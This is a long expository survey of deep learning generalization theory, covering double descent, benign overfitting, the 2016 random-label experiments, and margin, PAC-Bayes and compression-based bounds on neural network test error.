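The test error of these networks fell steadily as they grew, without the rise that textbooks predicted. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proposed a curve that includes both this fall and the textbook U. As a model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent.

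Their clearest example used 10,000 MNIST images and random features, which amount to a hidden layer with fixed random weights. They trained only the output weights, choosing the minimum-norm solution when several fitted the training data perfectly. At exactly 10,000 features, the model was useless as a classifier. With many more features, its error fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve, and a model with infinitely many features did best. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. This supports the 2014 conjecture, although here the researchers had imposed the preference for small norms.

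They found the same shape in random forests and in fully trained networks with one hidden layer. For networks trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

Earlier researchers had seen parts of this curve. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traced the peak to a 1989 experiment on minimum-norm linear regression by Vallet and colleagues, who varied the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues gave a theoretical analysis in 1990, and Duin published very similar curves for real data in 2000. Belkin and colleagues extended the finding to many more kinds of model.

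### Why the error peaks

Suppose we fit one weight to one noisy example, so that *w* = *y*/*x*. If *x* is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in *y* becomes an error of 10 in the weight. With 100 features of typical size 1, the minimum-norm fit spreads the effect of the same error over all 100 weights, so the weight vector moves by a distance of only about 0.01.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the general case for linear networks. Along each direction in the input data, fitting multiplies the noise variance by 1/λ, where λ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. When there are about as many examples as weights, some values of λ are tiny but not zero, so the noise causes very large errors. With twice as many weights as examples, half the directions have λ = 0, and gradient descent never changes the weights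 along them. For large random datasets, the other values of λ are all above about 0.09.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a formula for the resulting error. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, *r*² the squared length of the true weights, and σ² the noise variance. For large problems with independent features of equal variance, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

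σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

*r*²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

With *r*² = 5 and σ² = 1:

| Features per example (γ) | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The variance falls after the peak because more features allow a fit with smaller weights. The bias grows because the examples reveal less and less of the space of possible weights. In this model the second descent never gets as low as the first, so double descent does not mean that larger models are always better. For comparison, always predicting zero would give an error of 5. If each feature is instead a noisy measurement of a few underlying variables, extra features carry useful information, and error can keep falling as their number grows.

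### Noise, training time and regularization

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in modern networks. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels showed only a plateau near the threshold, but the plateau grew into a peak as the researchers added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared even without added label noise. The researchers suggested that label noise is just one way of making the data hard for a model to fit.

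They also proposed that the peak in test error depends on the whole training procedure. They defined a procedure's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error, and predicted that test error peaks when this equals the number of examples in use. Longer training raises the complexity, and some large networks got better, then worse, then better again during a single run. More examples move the peak toward larger models, which is why some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Stopping training early usually removed the peak, but not for residual networks on CIFAR-100.

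The hypothesis is useful but imprecise. The researchers chose the cutoff for "nearly zero" by rule of thumb, and they allow error to rise or fall close to the threshold.

These results help explain why the 2014 curves had no peak. MNIST digits are easy to classify, and Belkin and colleagues point out that a sweep over sizes can miss a narrow peak. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reported a similar experiment on MNIST with training sets of several sizes. Test error again fell steadily with width after training error reached zero, with no clear peak.

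Explicit regularization can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that for linear regression with independent features of equal variance, a well-tuned penalty on squared weights makes error fall steadily as either the data or the model grows. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 behaved largely the same way when the researchers tuned weight decay separately for each size. But they also constructed a counterexample, a two-feature problem in which a second example slightly raises the expected error even with the best penalty.

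*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) found that averaging networks also helps. With 20% wrong labels, single networks had a peak in test loss, but averages over networks sampled at random from those that fit well did not. This fits Neal's case for large Bayesian networks and suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fragile fit.

Some researchers think the curve looks strange only because its horizontal axis shows the number of weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated the effective number of parameters that networks use on new inputs, and found evidence that larger networks do not necessarily learn functions that are more complex on those inputs. By this measure, the results no longer conflict with the U-shaped curve. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the theory is rigorous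 for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but nobody has a complete account of deep nonlinear networks.

### Benign overfitting

A separate puzzle is how a model can memorize wrong labels and still predict well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit does this almost as well as the best possible linear rule. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in *k* directions and weakly in a great many others. Up to a constant factor, the noise in *n* labels then adds

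σ² (*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*)

to the test error, where *R* is the effective number of weak directions. If they all have equal variance, *R* is simply their number. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the two fractions add up to 0.02.

It works because each example has a nearly unique combination of values in the weak directions. The fit can use that combination to reproduce a wrong label, and a new example will rarely share it. In the words of *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), "the noise is stored but not expressed". The weak directions must also have little total variance, or the fit will lose too much of the true signal in them.

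Trained networks only partly reach this ideal. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained a large residual network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the added error remained as the training set grew. They call this tempered overfitting. A simple case is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 10% of its predictions are wrong with plenty of data. In their experiments, networks that stopped training early overfitted benignly. They class overfitting at the double-descent peak as catastrophic.

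The 2014 result with 5% wrong labels is compatible with tempered overfitting, since error can fall as the network grows even if the wrong labels raise it somewhat at every size. Theory has not yet established whether overfitting is tempered on such data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the inputs to have significantly more dimensions than there are examples. Neyshabur and colleagues used 2,000 images of 100 pixels each, so they had far more examples than dimensions.

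## The random-label experiments of 2016 and 2017

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels with random ones, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues had randomly changed only 5%. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and no image's label gave any clue to another's, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

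### What the networks could fit

Most of the experiments used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 per training image. They used the same settings for stochastic gradient descent with true and random labels.

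| Network | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularization | Test accuracy, true labels, without regularization | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% |

After training on random labels, every network classified about 10% of the test images correctly, no better than guessing. The loss was slow to start falling but then fell quickly. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Lawrence Chan reads the results as showing that fitting random labels took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting true ones.

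The researchers also rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranged the pixels of each image differently, and replaced the images with random noise. Inception fitted all three altered datasets too. Its loss began to fall sooner on noise than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do and are therefore easier to tell apart.

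When only some of the labels were random, training error still reached zero, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks therefore learned the pattern that remained in the data while memorizing the wrong labels.

The result largely held on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted any settings for the task.

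### Switching regularization off

In the table above, "with regularization" means weight decay for the fully connected networks, and weight decay plus random cropping for the other two. Removing it lowered test accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The architecture mattered much more on this dataset. With no regularization in either network, Inception's test accuracy was 33 points higher than the three-layer network's.

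Regularization made a bigger difference on ImageNet:

| Regularization | Test accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 77.8% |
| Data augmentation only | 73.0% |
| Weight decay only | 67.2% |
| None | 59.8% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalization. The network did not need it to do far better than guessing, which would give 0.1% accuracy here, but removing it almost doubled the error rate, from 22% to 40%. Much of the benefit came from data augmentation, which gives the network extra information about the task, for example that a mirror image of a dog still shows a dog.

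Experiments that trained networks on random labels with regularization switched on showed that regularization is not sufficient. With weight decay, Inception still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet failed to. Inception also fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout. These tests used standard penalty strengths, and a strong enough penalty would stop any network from memorizing.

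### What the experiment rules out

The argument against the classical explanation goes as follows:

1. The architecture, the training algorithm, the images and the number of examples are the same in both runs. Only the labels differ.
2. Without regularization, Inception has a generalization gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.
3. A bound that depends only on what the two runs share has the same value for both. It must hold for random labels, so it must be at least 90 points.
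4. Such a bound cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels.

The VC bound is of this kind. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, resembles the experiment itself. For *n* inputs and a class of functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it is

average over random labels σ of [ the largest value of (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) over all *f* in the class ]

where each σᵢ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. For a single fixed function the average is zero. For a class that can fit every labeling it is 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on test error is useless.

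Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the classical theory cannot be defended by considering only the functions that training can reach, which might form a much smaller class. If that class were small, the networks would have had high training error on random labels. They had almost none, so the reachable functions include ones that memorize random labels.

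The same problem affects uniform stability, which measures how much an algorithm's predictions can change when one training example is replaced. Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier used it to prove a bound for stochastic gradient descent. But uniform stability is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the data or on the solution that training finds. Bartlett's bound, for example, uses the margins and the size of the weights, which could be quite different after training on random labels. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that his theorem does not cover units of the form max(0, ·), and doubted that later versions explained their results. Other theorists responded with a long series of new bounds.

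Sterkenburg and colleagues see a problem with explanations that appeal to the simplicity of the solution. The classical guarantees depend on the function class being small, and they hold just as well when every function in it is complicated. So anyone who says that training prefers simple solutions still has to show why that kind of simplicity suits real data.

They also argue that no useful bound on the gap can exist for a network that fits noisy data perfectly. If even the best possible rule gets a share *q* of new labels wrong, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least *q*, however many examples it was trained on. This is correct, but calling every such bound useless seems too strong, because a bound of 10% would still be informative if *q* were 2%.

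### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can memorize any desired outputs for *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiments, this is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network they trained.

The construction starts by choosing a direction *a* along which no two inputs have the same position. Number the inputs in order of their positions *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *x*ₙ, and place a threshold *b*ⱼ just before each *x*ⱼ. The network is

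*c*(*z*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max(0, *a* · *z* − *b*ⱼ)

Hidden unit *j* outputs zero for every input before the *j*th. We can therefore choose *w*₁ to fit the first input, then *w*₂ to fit the second without changing the output for the first, and so on.

Suppose three inputs have positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first input requires 0.5*w*₁ = 1, so *w*₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 · 2 + 0.5*w*₂ = 0, so *w*₂ = −6. The third then gives *w*₃ = 10. The output climbs past the last input and reaches 7 at position 4, so the network has memorized its examples without learning a sensible rule.

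The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. The experiments supply that part.

### The same puzzle in linear models

A linear model with at least as many features as examples can usually fit any labels too, in infinitely many ways. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the curvature of the loss is the same at all of these solutions, so curvature cannot explain why some generalize better than others. But stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so if it fits the data exactly, it ends at the minimum-norm solution.

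This solution often predicts well. The researchers computed it for MNIST using a Gaussian kernel, which amounts to a linear model with infinitely many fixed features, and got a test error of 1.2%. A standard image-processing step lowered the error to 0.6%. Adding a penalty on the weights did not improve either result. On CIFAR-10, the error was 46% using the raw pixels and 17% using features from a convolutional network with random filters. Adding a penalty lowered the 17% error to 15%.

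However, a smaller norm did not always mean a lower error. Adding the processing step raised the norm of the MNIST solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its errors. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story". The comparison shows that the norm alone cannot explain why some features work better than others. Since the two norms refer to different features, the norm may still matter when the features stay the same.

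### How training differs on real data and noise

A network that can memorize does not necessarily do so when the labels are real. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) looked for differences during training. If a network memorized its examples one by one, the examples should all be about equally hard to learn. The researchers trained 100 networks from different starting weights for one pass through the data and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

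With real data, the networks got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels still showed some differences beyond chance, so the networks were using some shared patterns even there.

Several other measurements separated real data from noise:

- **Influence of single examples.** The researchers calculated how much the loss would change if they slightly altered an example used earlier in training. In small networks trained on 1,000 digits, only a few real examples had a large effect, whereas almost every random one did.
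- **Training time.** Adding examples lengthened training much more when the data contained noise. A new real example mostly repeats known patterns, while a random one is another item to memorize.
- **Complexity of the learned function.** They measured the share of validation images whose predicted class would flip after a change too small for a person to see. This share was higher after training on noise, and it grew during training.

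When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could greatly slow memorization of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. Explicit regularization can therefore affect memorization and generalization differently, which the tests with standard settings had not shown.

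Arpit and colleagues concluded that a useful measure of capacity has to depend on the dataset. This fits the logic of the random-label experiment, which they accepted. But their measurements do not explain why networks find solutions that generalize, and they wrote that this was still unclear. The contrast between patterns and memorization is also less sharp than it sounds, because nearest-neighbor prediction, their standard example of a memorizing method, can work well on new data.

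Training on random labels can help a network learn real labels later. Maennel and colleagues, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), trained networks on randomly labeled photographs and then on new photographs with real labels. The first stage helped with the second in some settings, but in others it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

### The reply from statistical mechanics

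Martin and Mahoney (2017) argued in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* that the results looked strange only to people who thought in terms of worst-case bounds. In the 1980s and 1990s, physicists had studied what typically happens when the number of examples *m* and the number of weights *N* grow together. In this setting, the ratio α = *m*/*N*, called the load, determines how well a network generalizes, and a small change in the load can change generalization abruptly.

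Their main example is a single threshold unit whose weights can only be −1 or 1. A "student" unit has to match the labels given by a "teacher" of the same kind. If both have 100 weights and differ in 15, the student will be wrong on about 25% of new examples. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ such students, and each has a chance of about 0.75ᵐ of fitting *m* examples. On average, some 50,000 of them still fit after 100 examples, and about 10⁻⁸ after 200.

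Very few students are only slightly wrong, because changing even one weight causes a noticeable number of errors. In large units, once the load passes a critical value, the teacher is almost the only student that still fits, and test error drops suddenly to zero. If the weights can take any value, there are always students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and test error falls smoothly.

Martin and Mahoney proposed that randomizing labels lowers the load, because it leaves fewer informative examples for a network of the same capacity. With enough random labels, the load falls below the critical value, and the network fits the training data but generalizes badly. In their model, early stopping can prevent this by acting like a rise in temperature in a physical system.

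Martin and Mahoney's reply shows that perfect fitting and poor generalization were already familiar in simple models. It is less convincing as an explanation of the 2016 results, because Zhang and colleagues saw test error rise steadily with the share of random labels, without a sudden jump. The theory also allows smooth changes, but then it makes few specific predictions. Martin and Mahoney described their account as qualitative and warned against applying it too broadly to realistic networks. They also said the random-label result had not been easy to reproduce.

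### What the paper ended

The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. In a presentation on the paper, Jason Hartford quoted a review summary that called it "definitely groundbreaking work". The authors republished it in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a short survey of later research.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which large neural networks are simple. In the 2021 version of their paper, they dropped that sentence and compared the field with machine learning in the 1960s. Theorists could then prove that the perceptron, an early learning method for a single threshold unit, generalizes if some setting of its weights labels all the data correctly. In 2021 there was still no comparable theorem to explain the success of nonlinear networks.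 Zhang and colleagues listed new bounds, work on implicit bias and double descent as progress, and recommended their random-label experiment as a test. If a proposed measure of generalization has the same value for true and random labels, it cannot be a good one.

Chan was harsher in April 2026, writing that the paper "arguably killed classical deep learning theory". Chan used that term for the attempt to explain trained networks with the bounds of statistical learning theory, and admitted that the claim was a bit of an exaggeration. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan took a more favorable view of research on infinitely wide networks, but still considered the 2016 results, together with a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and a colleague, "genuinely damning" for older approaches, including PAC-Bayes bounds.

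Chan is right about measures that depend only on the class of functions and the algorithm. The random-label experiment alone does not refute PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves a distribution over weights from a prior fixed before training. That distance can be larger for random labels than for true ones. Chan also argues that explanations based on weight size must fail because networks generalize without weight decay. This does not follow, since gradient descent may find small weights without a penalty, as it does in the linear models in the same paper.

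## The search for a complexity measure that predicts test error

The random-label experiments showed that a useful complexity measure had to depend on more than the architecture and the training algorithm. From 2017 on, theorists proved many bounds on test error that depend on the trained network, hoping to find a kind of complexity that stays small even when the network has millions of weights.

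### Margins and the size of the weights

Bartlett's 1996 bound already used the margin and the size of the weights, but it grew very quickly with depth. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a version better suited to deep networks. A weight matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any of them. Units of the form max(0, ·) never increase the distance between two signals, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the output can change when the input changes. The new measure multiplies this product by a correction factor:

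*R* = (Πᵢ ‖*A*ᵢ‖) · [ Σᵢ (‖*A*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖*A*ᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

Here *A*ᵢ holds the weights of layer *i*, ‖*A*ᵢ‖ is its spectral norm, and *M*ᵢ is a reference matrix chosen in advance, which can be zero. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. If no input is longer than *B*, then with high probability over *m* random examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

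test error ≤ share of training examples with margin γ or less + *BR*/(γ√*m*)

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It is meaningful only when divided by *R*. Doubling every weight in a five-layer network multiplies all its scores, and therefore its margins, by 32 without changing any of its answers. The product of the spectral norms also grows by a factor of 32, so the ratio stays the same.

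Bartlett and his co-authors tested the measure on AlexNet trained without any regularization. The raw margins were similar for true and random CIFAR-10 labels, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Normalized margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Weight decay had little effect on either the margins or test error.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound more simply, from how much noise can be added to the weights before the outputs change by a fraction of the margin. They also worked out when such a bound is tighter than one based on counting weights. Even in the most favorable case, it is tighter for a network with five layers of 1,000 units only if each weight matrix has the equivalent of far fewer than 200 equally strong patterns.

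### PAC-Bayes bounds

Neyshabur and his co-authors built on a theorem that David McAllester proved in the late 1990s. It concerns a network with noisy weights. We fix a prior distribution *P* over the weights before seeing the data, training produces another distribution *Q*, and the network draws fresh weights from *Q* for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error of *Q* ≤ training error of *Q* + √( [KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*m*/δ)] / (2(*m* − 1)) )

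The KL term is the description length, in nats, that Hinton and van Camp assigned to their noisy weights. The theorem holds for any prior that does not depend on the data, and a bad prior only loosens the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a PAC-Bayes bound to give the first nonvacuous guarantees, meaning guarantees of error better than guessing, for networks with many more weights than examples. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. Starting from the trained weights, they gave each weight its own noise level and minimized the bound by gradient descent, which increased the noise on weights where it did little harm to accuracy. They centered the prior on the random initial weights, so the bound penalized the weights only for how far they had moved.

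| Hidden layers | Weights | Cost of the noisy weights in bits | Test error with noise | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 7,400 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 8,400 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 11,300 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | 50.3% | None |

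These guarantees come from a sharper form of the formula above. The formula as given above would yield about 24% for the first network. That network's weights took less than 0.02 bits each to describe. Listing the 55,000 labels takes 55,000 bits. The network for true labels took far fewer bits than the list, and the one for random labels took about five times as many as the list, so the bound passes the random-label test.

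Dziugaite and Roy's bound is still several times the real error, and it applies to the noisy network, not the one that ordinary training produced. They also evaluated older norm-based bounds on their trained networks, and all of these bounds were vacuous.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists had mostly accepted that their bounds were too large, but hoped that they would at least rise and fall with test error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether they do so as the size of the training set changes. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights on one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

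As the number of training examples *m* grew, test error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as *m*^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to *m*. The two spectral-norm bounds above therefore grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces test error by about 70% but makes the bounds more than six times as large. Even the VC bound shrinks with more data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the pattern is not universal, but if a bound explains generalization, the batch size should not determine whether it rises or falls with more data.

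Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the method of proof was at fault. All these bounds rest on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. The usual way to tighten such a guarantee is to shrink the class. They shrank it as far as possible, keeping only the functions that training produces on typical datasets, and constructed a simple problem in which the guarantee still fails.

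Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label *y* (−1 or +1), and *D* noise coordinates. The signal part is 2*y**u*, where *u* is a fixed vector of length 1/√*m*. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector whose squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up all the training inputs multiplied by their labels. A positive score, after multiplying by the correct label, means a right answer. Suppose there are 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example:

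| Input | Score from the signal | Score from the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | Right |
| New example | 4 | Random, typically about 1 in size | Almost always right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | Wrong |

The classifier has memorized the noise in its training set, but this doesn't hurt its accuracy on new examples because their noise is unrelated to the training noise. But if we reverse the noise in every training example, the classifier misclassifies all of them.

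Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. Ignoring every classifier's reversed set would mean ignoring most datasets. The bound must therefore cover a dataset on which some classifier in the class has an error of 100%, even though that classifier's test error is near 0. This gap means the bound can be no smaller than about 1. Shrinking the class further does not help, since every classifier left in it already generalizes well.

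Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained it on *m* examples, with *m* between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√*m*. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were 60,000. Two-dimensional slices showed that the decision boundary bulged past the other sphere near a training point, so the moved point still got its old label, while around new points the boundary usually ran between the spheres.

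They conjectured that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations around the training examples. The fluctuations rarely affect predictions on new inputs, but they make the bound useless. Theorists of benign overfitting describe something similar in linear regression, although here the labels contain no errors.

Chan's view that this paper also counts against PAC-Bayes bounds is partly right. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. But they suggested that the successful bounds work because noise or compression removes the fluctuations, in which case Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee for the noisy network would still hold. A step from the modified network back to the original is still missing. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good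 bound, but no uniform-convergence argument can extend that bound to the trained classifier. The results also don't settle whether such bounds work for networks trained with weight decay.

### Ranking the measures

A measure could be useless as a guarantee and still predict which of two networks will generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures for this ability. They took three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and dropout, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They trained all the networks to about the same loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted the gap between training and test performance.

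They scored each measure by rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks it ordered correctly minus the share it ordered wrongly. A measure can score well by detecting just one influential setting. For example, one that tracked only depth would have scored 0.36. They therefore computed a second score by comparing networks that differed in a single setting and averaging the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this second score.

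| Measure | All pairs | One setting varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered about three-quarters of the pairs wrongly. The path norm, which combines the weights along every path from input to output, did better. The best measure in the table was a form of sharpness, which depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before training error reaches 10%.

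Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. A theory can correctly predict the effect of more data and have a good average, yet get the effect of depth backwards. They compared 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and looked for each measure's worst case. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting. Most of the measures did predict the effect of more training data. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalization larger than chance variation.

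They also explained how a valid bound can use a quantity that has no causal effect on test error. For example, the norm of a support vector machine's learned weights gives a bound on its test error. Multiplying those weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged. The algorithm and the data determine the norm, which predicts test error only as long as nobody changes it directly.

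Deep networks show the same problem during ordinary training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a large residual network on small pictures of clothing with different optimizers and step sizes. Test error barely changed, but the path norm varied widely. With one common optimizer, it started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another, it started near 0.1 and moved up and down, and a smaller step size brought it back above 100,000. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ greatly in difficulty.

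A bound based on the evidence of a Gaussian process ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the drop in test error as the amount of data grew. The bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot reflect any effect of the optimizer or of features learned in training.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Better proofs will not remove all of these failures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows a limit on any formula that estimates test error from the training set and the learned function alone. If a class has VC dimension *d* and there are at most *d*/2 training examples, every such formula is wrong by at least about one-eighth for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data distribution.

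The oatmeal example shows why. Suppose a learner has tried five bowls and picks one of the eight rules that fit the results. That rule may be wrong about none of the three untried bowls or all of them, depending on which rule is true. A formula that uses only the five results and the chosen rule returns the same number whichever rule is true.

Knowing the algorithm helps in bounding test error, but only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of tasks well, no bound for it can be tight on all data. One example is the task of learning whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. They recommend proving bounds for particular combinations of algorithm and data. Like the related no-free-lunch theorem, this result does not make bounds useless on real data, but it does mean that a tight bound must contain an assumption about the data, even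 if it is unstated.

### The case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson makes that assumption openly and argues that it is enough. He recommends very flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions. On this view, researchers went wrong by treating an inductive bias as a restriction on what a model can represent.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of Σⱼ γʲ*w*ⱼ², where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on *x*, but 1,024 if it is on *x*¹⁰. The model fits a simple curve when the data are simple, yet it can also pass through every point of pure noise. A smaller version, of order 15, matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same order, whatever the size of the dataset. Wilson also used a Gaussian process to repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment with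 partly random labels. It fitted all the labels, and its test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones, as in the original networks.

For the theory, Wilson relies on a descendant of the Occam bound that allows training errors and gives shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. If a compressed file of *C* bits is enough to reproduce the trained network, then with probability at least 1 − δ

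test error ≤ training error + √( [*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)] / (2*m*) )

To compute this bound, one trains a network, compresses it and measures the file size. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 1-kilobyte file limits the gap to about 24 percentage points, and a file of more than 18 kilobytes gives no guarantee. A million weights at 32 bits each take 4,000 kilobytes, so a network of that size must compress to less than half a percent of its original size to get any guarantee. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and others that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Such bounds can also become tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks often compress to smaller files.

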